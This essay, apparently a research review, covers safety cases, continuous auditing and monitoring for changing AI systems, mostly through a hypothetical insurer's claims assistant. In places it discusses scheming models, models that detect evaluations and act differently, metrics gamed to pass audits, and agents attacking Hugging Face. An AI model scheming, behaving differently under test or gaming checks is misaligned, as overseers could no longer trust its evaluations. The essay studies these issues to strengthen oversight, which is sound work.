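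At 2,995 trials per configuration, four updates a year would take 11,980 trials, which an expert could check in about 400 hours. If the plan let staff switch the five tools on and off freely, each update would require testing 32 configurations, and the checking would take about 12,800 hours a year.

Limits on tools can also contain failures that nobody has predicted. Suppose the payment software caps payments at £500 per claim and £20,000 per day, and makes no payments each day until staff have reviewed the previous day's. The assistant can't change these limits. A new adapter might make the assistant misread policies, give in to angry customers or fail in some unforeseen way, but it could pay out no more than £20,000 before someone checked. The insurer can promise this without listing every possible mistake.

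The cap wouldn't protect a customer whose claim the assistant wrongly rejected, or one whose private data it disclosed. To reduce these risks, the plan could have the assistant send staff any claim it would reject, and give it access to only one customer's records at a time.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) takes a similarly narrow approach in statistics. Its theory covers an AI analyst that keeps changing how it makes decisions, and its guarantees control one kind of error, which is taking a consequential action that the truth doesn't justify, such as declaring two drugs equivalent when they are not. The analyst can also decline to act or refer the study to a human expert. An insurer might likewise seek a guarantee about wrong payments alone, which is much easier to support than one about everything its assistant might do.

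Because of the risk of emergent misalignment, even under a narrow plan the insurer should test refusals and honesty as well as flood claims, and set standards for the training data. Adding a tool, raising the payment limit or attaching a second adapter would require a new approval.

The base model may be the hardest part to hold fixed. If the insurer rents it from another company, that company could withdraw the approved snapshot at any time. The flood adapter would then run on a base the plan doesn't cover, if it ran at all. The plan should require the insurer to switch off automatic payments when this happens and leave them off until it has approval for the new combination.

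## Can a safety argument be kept valid as its system changes?

A company can keep a safety argument valid through a change if it has recorded which parts of the system each claim depends on and someone checks the reasoning as well as the test results. Engineers call such an argument a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aerospace, rail and nuclear industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

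*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "staff stop most of the assistant's mistakes". Evidence establishes a fact, such as the result of a trial in which staff found 194 of 200 planted mistakes. The argument explains why that fact supports the claim. It usually relies on assumptions, here that real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones and that staff see each decision before it takes effect. If an assumption stops being true, the trial result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

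### A safety case for the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer first approves its assistant only for drafting decisions, with the payment tool off. The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for drafting decisions that staff then approve. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What the support depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant makes a serious mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims | 2,995 test claims without one | Same snapshot, adapter, instructions and tools as in the test; test claims that resemble real ones |
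| 2. Staff stop about 97% of its mistakes before they do harm | Staff found 194 of 200 planted mistakes | Staff see every draft before it takes effect |
| 3. The assistant can't move money | The permission settings | The payment tool stays off |
| 4. It sees only one customer's records at a time | A security test of the policy database | No other tool returns customer records |
| 5. Engineers can restore the previous version within an hour | A rollback drill | Same components as in the drill |

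Claims 1 and 2 together give a rough limit on how often a serious mistake gets past staff:

0.001 × 0.03 = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000 claims

The insurer then switches on the payment tool, so that the assistant can settle claims of up to £500 by itself. Staff review the payments the next day. The weights haven't changed, but only one of the five claims survives:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
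| 1. Few serious mistakes | Needs new evidence | The model now reads the tool's description, and it can make a new kind of mistake, such as entering the wrong amount |
| 2. Staff stop mistakes | Fails | Staff see the decision after the money has gone |
| 3. Can't move money | Fails | It now can |
| 4. One customer at a time | Survives | The database still enforces the limit, provided the payment tool doesn't show other customers' bank details |
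| 5. Quick rollback | Needs new evidence | The drill didn't include the payment tool or its permissions |

The top claim fails too, because it covers only drafting. If the assistant handles 100 claims a day, the old limit allowed one uncaught serious mistake about every 11 months. Without staff approval, the same accuracy allows one every ten days.

The insurer could repair the case by making staff approve each payment in advance, which would restore claim 2. Or it could replace claim 3 with a weaker one, that the assistant can't pay more than £500 per insurance claim or £20,000 per day, and argue that losses of that size are acceptable.

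### Why the third column matters

The insurer found the failure of claim 2 by reading the list of dependencies. If its files had contained only "staff trial: 97%, passed", anyone checking the effects of new payment software would have had little reason to look there. The list also has to include what was absent, because a log of active components would omit the most important fact, that the payment tool was off.

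*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns, in its discussion of robots, that a claim about a deployed system can stop being true without an obvious failure. It recommends targeted regression tests after minor changes, and re-evaluating the system after a change to its core behaviour or physical authority. By analogy, giving an AI system permission to make payments calls for re-evaluation. Changes made by other companies matter too. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate ordinary software, lists redesigned screens, new permission prompts and altered tool interfaces among the changes that can undermine earlier assurance.

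Vague records, by contrast, lead to unnecessary retesting. If the insurer wrote "depends on the whole configuration" beside every claim, it would have to review the entire case for each new letter template. A survey by Cârlan and Gallina found that methods for analysing the effects of a change tend to be too pessimistic in this way, and that people still do most of the maintenance by hand. More precise records reduce retesting, but someone has to justify each one, just as Li and Chen require a stated premise before anyone reuses a statistical result.

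### The continuous-evolution pattern

Lee and colleagues offer an outline, the continuous-evolution pattern, for systems that developers keep changing. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this, a company provides:

- a scope that names the version and the limits on its use
- evidence that the update followed a formal change procedure, with controls for rolling it back
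- a comparison with the previous version, or with an alternative system, on safety tests
- live indicators, such as the rate of wrong payments, that stay within limits set in advance
- a record showing that someone rechecked and approved the revised case

Each piece of evidence has a date and a link to earlier versions. For a new flood adapter, the insurer would have to fill in all five items again but could keep the argument's structure.

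The continuous-evolution pattern accepts an update if tests show "no statistically significant degradation", so a company could get a worse version through by running a test too small to detect the difference. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues use the stricter non-inferiority rule, which would make the pattern safer.

Lee and colleagues didn't try this pattern on a changing system. Their case study applied a different one, for tasks without known correct answers, to a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between a person and the AI averaged 2.8%, compared with 3.0% between two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. The evidence seems weak, because two reviewers who share a bias will agree with each other. The study's 5% threshold was also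 loose, since an inconsistency of 4.9% would have met it despite being well above the 3.0% between two people.

The idea of updating a safety case along with its system predates this pattern. Asaadi, Denney and colleagues had written about it for autonomous systems by 2020, in *Dynamic assurance cases*, and Cârlan and colleagues applied it to the most capable AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Lee and colleagues describe the 2024 proposal as linking each claim to the current state of the system and partly automating the revision of the case when that state changes. The proposal focuses on how to carry out an update, while the 2026 pattern gives more detail on what the updated case should contain. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their method on a template for arguments about cyber risk, which can't show how well it would handle months of real updates.

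Lee and colleagues analysed 112 studies and found that no more than about 10% linked safety claims to monitoring of a system in use.

### Proofs that update part of the argument

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) automates some of this work for an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures radiation. It slows down if the level is above one limit, and stops and waits for people to retrieve it if the level is above a higher one.

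The researchers describe this behaviour in a mathematical model. They then use a model checker, which examines every state the model can reach, to prove that the robot follows its rules. A second tool calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. Their software turns the second tool's results into a written argument and regenerates it whenever those results or the properties under test change. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results to the argument by hand.

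The paper also describes how, after someone modifies the robot, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan new evidence for the last two groups according to its cost and each claim's importance for safety. But Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design stage, so this procedure is untested.

A proof about a model of the robot applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. If the radiation sensor reads too low, the robot could keep moving through a dangerous area even though every proof is correct. Language models are even harder to verify, because nobody can write a complete description of how one should behave. But the insurer could still use the method on the software around its language model. For example, it could prove that the payment software never pays more than £500 on a claim, whatever the assistant requests. That proof would still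 hold after any change of snapshot or adapter.

### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans and have situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It tested the model on stand-in tasks and concluded that the model didn't have both abilities.

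Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week for three months examining the case, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They first read it separately to avoid groupthink, then checked its logic, looked for ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case was inadequate. Throughout, they searched for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion.

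The reviewers couldn't tell which system the case covered. "The model" might have meant the weights alone, or the weights with tools, memory and safeguards. DeepMind didn't say how many copies were in use or what would happen to the case after a model update. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without these details, nobody can trace a change through the case as the insurer did with its payment tool. If DeepMind gave Gemini long-term memory, for example, nobody could tell from the case whether it still covered the system.

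DeepMind did set a time limit, extending the case to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable. They also pointed out that DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve abilities such as planning and situational awareness, which make a model more useful but weaken the argument that it can't scheme. They want developers to state which versions, uses and levels of capability a case covers, and to set triggers for re-evaluating it, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment.

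Some of the criticism concerned the reasoning itself, which assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the stealthiest people from causing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues give the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a counterexample. A faulty update, which involved no concealment, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example is weaker. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through faulty code in 2012, which is below their own threshold of $1 billion for severe financial harm.

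DeepMind could rerun its tests on every new version of Gemini and still miss this problem, because the tests measure only the abilities that the safety argument treats as necessary.

The reviewers held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it as research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review's main text doesn't report any reply to the criticisms.

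### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case written for a model's release does not cover harm during development. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an internal research model. The following month, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

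On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) had already included training and fine-tuning among the activities that a developer might justify with a safety case.

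Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, gives more detail:

- The documentation covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
- A second team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team must respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety, review the case, and each can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.
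- OpenAI keeps a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

The weights change throughout a training run, so a test of the model's alignment describes an earlier checkpoint. A claim about containment can last longer, because a barrier that keeps even the most capable checkpoint off the internet should contain the others too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI accordingly says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access. But a containment claim can fail without any change to the model if someone finds a hole in the barrier. The plan to pause affected runs is meant for that situation.

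The guidelines also extend dependency records from one model to another. OpenAI wants its training process to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or scoring answers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese news report. Under this approach, if the insurer's motor adapter had written training examples for its flood adapter, a fault in the motor adapter would reopen the flood adapter's safety case.

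By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company's own managers hold the vetoes, so the process depends on their willingness to stop a run on which it may already have spent a great deal. Giving auditors access to the case, as the guidelines propose, would help others judge whether the managers had good reason to continue.

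### Does a comparison inherit the old version's errors?

If the insurer's old and new snapshots both wrongly reject 8% of valid flood claims from tenants, a comparison would find no loss and the update would pass. Lee and colleagues found that published safety cases often include a claim that the system is no worse than a baseline but don't describe how well that baseline has been assured. In their own study, the baseline was a pair of human reviewers, and nobody could tell whether their scores were correct.

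Comparing the new version with the old one is sometimes still the right test. If the insurer would otherwise keep the old snapshot, replacing it with an equally faulty one does no extra harm. This argument weakens as use grows. An assistant that makes one serious mistake per 1,000 claims will make about two a year if it handles 2,000 claims, and about 200 if it handles 200,000. The argument also fails if the new version has a tool that makes each mistake more expensive.

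The insurer can add minimum standards that every version must meet, as in the plan for the fracture detector. It can also keep a list of the old version's known faults and test each new version for them. These measures work for faults that someone has found or thought to test for.

Errors in the argument are harder to catch. A company that updates an old safety case with new test results keeps the old assumptions, and better scores don't correct them. A counter-case is more likely to find these errors because its writers look for ways the system could cause harm without assuming the developer is right about how harm happens.

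### Can automatic updates keep a false argument convincing?

Suppose the insurer's software plants mistakes in the assistant's work every month and adds the staff's detection rate to the safety case. After the payment tool goes live, the rate stays at 97%. The monthly updates keep the evidence for claim 2 recent and accurate, so a dashboard would show the claim in green. But the claim is now false, because the staff find the mistakes a day after the money has gone out.

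*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites two conditions from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products: evidence must support every claim, and the evidence must be valid. Software can easily check that each claim has a recent result attached, but deciding whether the result supports the claim is much harder, because that may depend on an unwritten assumption.

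AI tools could make this worse. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that assurance cases traditionally assume that the system and its evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. With AI systems, other AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence, and changes may come too fast for people to maintain the case by hand. Lee and colleagues report that language models can draft parts of a safety case but struggle with accuracy and traceable evidence without human review. If an assumption fails, a model might also generate a plausible new reason to keep the claim.

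People can't fully review every version either. One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months over three months. At Cursor's pace, a developer would produce about 440 checkpoints in those three months.

A practical compromise is to divide the work between software and people according to how serious a mistake would be. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest automating updates to low-impact claims in the safety argument and leaving high-stakes ones to people. The insurer could let its software reopen any claim but require a person to approve the new evidence before closing one that involves payments. A false alarm would then take up some staff time, but a false claim about payments would be accepted only if both the software and a person missed the error.

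This protects only the claims whose dependencies someone has recorded. If nobody had recorded that staff review depends on the payment tool being off, claim 2 would never have reached a person. The insurer should also have someone outside the project reread the whole argument at fixed intervals, including the parts that have never triggered an alert.

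## Can audits and monitoring keep pace with the system?

Software can check a system after every change, but only for properties that someone has turned into a measurement. Claims that need expert judgement or concern rare events still take weeks or months to test. Monitoring means measuring a system while people use it, and an audit compares evidence with stated requirements. Continuous auditing uses new measurements from monitoring to update the audit's conclusion.

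### From a requirement to a measurement

*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from the European standards organisation ETSI, is meant to help companies meet the EU AI Act, although the Act doesn't require its method.

A company first collects the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to its system. It then works from each requirement to something a computer can measure. One of ETSI's invented examples is an assistant that summarises customer-support tickets and might reveal personal data:

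| Step | Result in ETSI's example |
|---|---|
| Find the sources | EU data protection law and the AI Act |
| Choose quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Write the requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| Choose a metric and limit | Personal data detected in at most 0.5% of outputs and log entries |
| Choose a measurement | A model that finds names, plus a search for patterns such as email addresses |
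| Set the frequency | Weekly, and whenever the company deploys a new version |

The company records all this in a file that also configures the automated checks. Stakeholders approve the file at the start, and again only after the system, its data or the requirements undergo "significant changes", but ETSI doesn't define "significant".

The assistant in the example scores 0.3% and passes. If it produced 10,000 outputs and log entries a week, about 30 would seem to contain personal data. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. A "conformant" status therefore means the measurements stayed within agreed limits, and some customers may still have suffered the harm.

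Each assessment cycle starts with either a planned trigger, such as a date or a system update, or an event, such as changed data, worse performance or a security anomaly. Software then gathers evidence such as logs, the weights in use, configuration files and incident reports. It compares this evidence with the limits and produces a report. The status may be compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The next cycle shows whether any correction worked.

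### A flood adapter goes through the cycle

Suppose the insurer has trained version 5 of its flood adapter and wants to use it with the payment tool on. The planned deployment triggers a cycle with four checks:

| Requirement | Limit | Version 5 | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few serious mistakes | None in 2,995 test claims | None | Pass |
| Refuses improper requests | At least 98% of 500 | 481 (96.2%) | Fail |
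| Protects other customers' data | Detected in at most 0.5% of outputs | 0.1% | Pass |
| Runs the weights that testers examined | Exact match | Match | Pass |

Version 5's status is non-compliant, so the insurer's own rules keep it out of service. Engineers improve the training data and produce version 6. All four checks run again because the weights have changed, and the refusal test uses 500 new requests so that the engineers can't pass it by training on the old ones. Version 6 refuses 493 of the new requests (98.6%), passes the other checks and goes into service.

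This pass is uncertain because, with 500 requests, the true refusal rate could easily be about 97%, which is below the limit. ETSI requires companies to identify known sources of uncertainty in a measurement and says they should quantify or document the variation. The insurer could also require the lower end of the likely range for the true rate to reach 98%.

Three weeks later a river floods. Staff review automatic payments the day after they are made and normally reverse about 2% of them. This week they reverse 9 out of 120, or 7.5%, which exceeds the limit of 4% and triggers another cycle. Many of the new claims involve rising groundwater, which the policy excludes and the test claims hardly covered. Although the adapter hasn't changed, the insurer switches off automatic payments, adds groundwater claims to the test set and starts work on version 7.

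Expert checking is the slow part, taking about 100 hours per version. At Cursor's pace, one expert could check only 150 claims before the next version arrived. If none contained a serious mistake, the insurer could say with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious mistakes was below about 1 in 50, which is far above its limit of 1 in 1,000.

### Who decides that the system conforms?

ETSI offers two main routes. In a self-assessment, the insurer reviews its own report and records the status. In a third-party assessment, the insurer gives the report and the evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. A secure connection can deliver new results automatically. Either route can also supply results for a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as they arrive.

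On both routes, the company under audit translates the requirements into metrics, sets up the measurements and supplies the evidence. ETSI says that an outside auditor should verify or formally accept the company's scope and metrics "where applicable". An auditor who skips this step could not notice that the insurer's four checks omit wrongly rejected claims. The company is also liable for the integrity of the evidence, so an auditor who reads only what arrives through the connection must trust the company not to leave anything out.

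### Matching checks to the speed of change

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. They warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend basing the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject can change. The last column applies their scheme to the insurer.

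| Subject | Type of check | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security practices | Deep review once or twice a year | Do managers act when staff report a fault? |
| Training runs, releases, incidents | Review after each event | Is the new flood adapter safe to use? |
| Model behaviour, configuration, users' habits | Continuous automated monitoring | How many payments do staff reverse? |

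Matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change avoids spending money on weekly interviews about safety culture, or relying on an annual test of a model that changes every month. But how often something changes is a poor guide to its importance. The insurer might change its payment limit only once in two years, and that change could multiply the largest possible loss by a hundred. Brundage and colleagues accept that impact and uncertainty should also affect how often checks happen.

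They also propose "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it. Information security and aviation already have similar rules.

It is difficult to decide which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification, such as how large a change in capability would be enough. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. ETSI's term "significant changes" and the EU Code of Practice's "materially undermined" leave this decision to judgement. Certificates will lapse constantly and people will ignore the warnings if the threshold is too low, but too high a threshold could leave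 a certificate valid for a system that behaves quite differently from the one that was certified.

Outside audits are also far from continuous today. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and describe the lowest, which typically takes a few weeks, as the peak of current practice. At the second level, auditors work for months and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Extensive continuous monitoring begins at the third level, which they consider very difficult today. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level and several million dollars a year for the top two.

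### Evidence that expires

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint dated 5 November, proposes an Evidence Validity Register that would record each piece of evidence with its expiry date, the exact configuration that produced it and its dependencies. A change would invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part, so R-BED avoids choosing one threshold for every change. The record for each claim would also state how independent the evidence is.

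R-BED separates a failure from the harm it causes, which helps to show what a change affects. For one kind of failure:

expected loss = chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × average size of the harm

In the insurer's safety case, staff who approved decisions in advance missed about 3% of the assistant's mistakes. If they review payments the next day instead, the share of mistakes not caught before payment rises from 3% to 100%, and the expected loss becomes about 33 times as large. If the assistant receives the same inputs as before, the tests of its accuracy and the estimate of the average harm remain valid, and only the evidence about staff approval no longer applies. A rule based on how much the model changed would not have detected the problem, because the model is the same.

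The register works only if someone lists the dependencies correctly, and updating a safety case has the same weakness. An expiry date offers some protection, because evidence with a missing dependency will still eventually come up for review. Srivastava describes the register as a proposal, says that no part of R-BED has been empirically validated, and sets out seven hypotheses for others to test. The preprint's worked example, a synthetic refund agent, shows how the procedure could expose a weak control even when the task score is good, but it can't show whether companies using R-BED would make better decisions.

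### Estimating risk from behaviour

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a statistical model that continually estimates a system's risk. CENTRY predicts how the system and its surroundings will interact, then measures how far actual events differ from the prediction. It uses the difference to update its estimates of the risk from the data, the hardware and the model. If the estimated risk from one of these sources rises too far, CENTRY can restrict how the system uses it.

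This could help the insurer detect a problem and also find its cause. For example, when staff reversed 7.5% of payments after the flood, CENTRY might have linked the rise in reversals to unfamiliar data rather than a faulty adapter. But Banerjee and Raju caution that behaviour alone may not show how much each source contributes.

CENTRY's basic version also leaves out external tools and human oversight, though according to the paper, users can add such components. Without them, CENTRY cannot attribute the 33-fold increase to the change in staff approval that caused it. CENTRY also looks for unexpected behavior, so it could learn to treat an old mistake as normal. For example, it might never flag an assistant that has always rejected 8% of tenants' valid claims.

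Banerjee and Raju prove mathematical results about CENTRY, including limits on false alarms and on the delay before detection. These results hold only under stated assumptions, which someone would have to check for each real system. The contributions they list don't include a trial on a deployed system.

### Inventories, lineage and bills of materials

All these methods need to know what is running. An AI bill of materials, the newest of the usual records, is a list of the parts that went into a system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program, to models and datasets. For version 6 of the flood adapter, the insurer would need roughly this:

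| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Snapshot, adapter and its strength, instructions, tools and permissions, memory, safeguards, date of deployment and a named owner |
| Lineage | Parent versions, training data, any model that wrote some of that data, training settings, and who made and approved each change |
| AI bill of materials | Base model, datasets, software libraries and outside services, each with its supplier, version and, where possible, a digital fingerprint |

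A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The insurer can use it to confirm that the running adapter is the one it tested. For a hosted model, the insurer may have only the identifier that the provider returns, which organisations should log under OWASP's standard.

Some companies could enforce these record-keeping requirements automatically. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes release software that blocks updates that don't meet a safety threshold or lack a verifiable origin.

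A complete record doesn't show that a system behaves safely, because it lists the system's parts without showing how training combined them. Version 5 of the flood adapter could have had an approved base model, lawful training data and a matching fingerprint, and it would still have refused too few improper requests. The records are most useful after someone finds a fault. If a batch of old claims files turns out to contain wrong decisions, the insurer can look up which adapters were trained on it and retest those first.

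### Why deployed systems are hard to monitor

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the wider difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

The study divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. ETSI's method fits compliance best, but a system can meet every written requirement and still confuse its users. Participants and papers described problems such as detecting gradual change, keeping logs across many computers and identifying deceptive behaviour. The study collects expert opinion, so it can't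 show how often each problem occurs.

In a summary of the report, NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing among the open questions. Checking more often isn't automatically better, because repeated tests also produce more false alarms.

**Rare, severe harms.** Suppose the assistant handles 100 claims a day and makes a disastrous error in 1 in every 100,000. On average, the insurer will see one such error every 2.7 years. It has a 69% chance of seeing none in its first year, so a clean year is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 similar insurers pooled their reports, they would see about one a day. But Rao and colleagues at NIST list the lack of shared information about incidents among the main barriers to monitoring.

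To investigate a wrong decision, the insurer needs to know what the customer wrote and which records the assistant read. Storing this creates another collection of sensitive data that someone could steal. ETSI calls for encryption and restricted access, and its support-ticket example keeps the evidence for 180 days, so a fault discovered after seven months would be much harder to trace. Outside auditors add to the risk. Brundage and colleagues describe a secure computing environment that would protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's tests, but its trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in public service.

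An insurer that rents its base model can't inspect the weights. ETSI proposes a "chain of assurance", in which the insurer's software queries the supplier's software for the model's current conformity status. This requires the supplier's cooperation. The supplier may also have tested for different things, so a "compliant" status might not cover flood claims. The insurer can still run its own tests and use the change detectors described earlier.

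**Models that recognise tests.** Rao and colleagues at NIST point to cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. Monitoring real claims reduces this problem, but real claims don't come with correct answers to check against. The insurer could mix invented claims into the normal queue and block any payments on them. This works only if the model can't tell the invented claims from the real ones.

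**Metrics can become targets.** ETSI's privacy metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which software detects personal data. Suppose it detects personal data in 60 out of 10,000, or 0.6%, which is over the limit. If engineers make the system write another 10,000 routine log entries, the share falls to 0.3% and the system passes, with the same 60 leaks. This can happen unintentionally if an engineer adds the entries for an unrelated reason. The insurer could count leaks per customer instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own metrics, set the pass marks before seeing results and keep test questions out of the company's training data.

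### Does continuous auditing find faults sooner?

It seems obvious that frequent checks find faults sooner, but this depends on how good each check is. Suppose a fault starts at a random time, checks take place every T days, and each one has an independent chance d of detecting the fault. The average delay before detection is:

T × (1/d − 1/2)

Weekly automated check that detects 10% of such faults: 7 × (10 − 0.5) ≈ 67 days

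Monthly expert review that detects 90%: 30 × (1.11 − 0.5) ≈ 18 days

The weekly check takes more than three times as long as the annual audit to find the fault. The real gap may be wider, since an automated test that misses a fault once will probably miss it again for the same reason, and a test that doesn't measure the fault will never find it. But if the software detects a fault every time, a weekly check finds it in 3.5 days on average, compared with six months for an annual audit.

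There is little field evidence to settle this question. ETSI's specification contains two invented examples and no trial. In the second example, a sales-forecasting model fails because customers' behaviour has changed, and the company plans to retrain it within about a week. The example illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that a periodic audit would have taken longer to find the fault.

Many of the 44 studies Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose designs or prototypes, while fewer test them in realistic use or over long periods. Most of the mechanisms handle one part of the work, such as detecting a change or keeping a record, and rarely pass a warning to the person who must act on it. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. For now, the claim that continuous auditing catches faults earlier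 rests mainly on reasoning like the calculation above.

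## Should assessment attach to the model, the system or the organisation?

A developer is usually best placed to test its model for dangerous abilities, but the company that connects the model to tools and customers has to test the finished system. Neither test shows how the developer uses its models internally or protects them from theft, which is the main reason to assess the organisation as well. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of testing as upstream and downstream work. Upstream work examines whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a bomb, whatever its eventual use. Downstream work examines a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather.

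### The case for the model

An AI system's abilities usually come mainly from its base model. Goemans and colleagues concede this, even though they want policy to look beyond the model. Most developers also still release updates as separate snapshots, so testers can report exactly which one they examined.

Testing the model once also saves a lot of work. If a full assessment takes a team 20 working days, 1,000 insurers repeating it on the same base model would spend 20,000 team-days, or about 80 years of one team's time. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a company putting a known model to a new use has to identify the risks of that use but can keep the existing list of the model's own risks. Reuse works less well after fine-tuning, which can add misbehaviour that the base model didn't have.

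Assessing models also helps regulators. Caputo (2025) explains that they can track the resources that large training runs need and predict roughly how capable the resulting models will be, so they can concentrate on a few large companies and leave users alone. But Caputo sees growing evidence that developers are moving away from improving models through larger training runs. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training probably fell well short of the usual legal thresholds for compute. This is a good reason not to use compute to decide which models to test, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing models.

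### The case for the system

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without knowing its context. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which is never shown to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They therefore want most defences, such as email scanners and website blocklists, placed where the attack happens.

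The insurer's assistant has the same problem. A request to pay £400 into a new bank account looks identical whether the customer has changed banks or a thief has taken over the customer's email. No test of the base model can distinguish the two cases, but the insurer can phone the customer to check.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and says its argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as bias and accidents. It also allows exceptions for content that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. It still supports model testing, in which outside testers would use models to find out what attackers have become able to do, so that others can prepare. Its disagreement with Cullen (2024) is therefore narrower than the two titles suggest. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen replies that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others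 at the level of the system or its use.

Assessing systems has two practical drawbacks. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that companies that buy a model often don't receive the details of how its developer evaluated it, so the people who best understand how the system is used may know the least about the model. Rules about use can also apply very broadly. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have made companies write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that its wording might have covered an employer that only advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

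### The case for the organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful AI. They argue that a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep operating and changing what they have sold.

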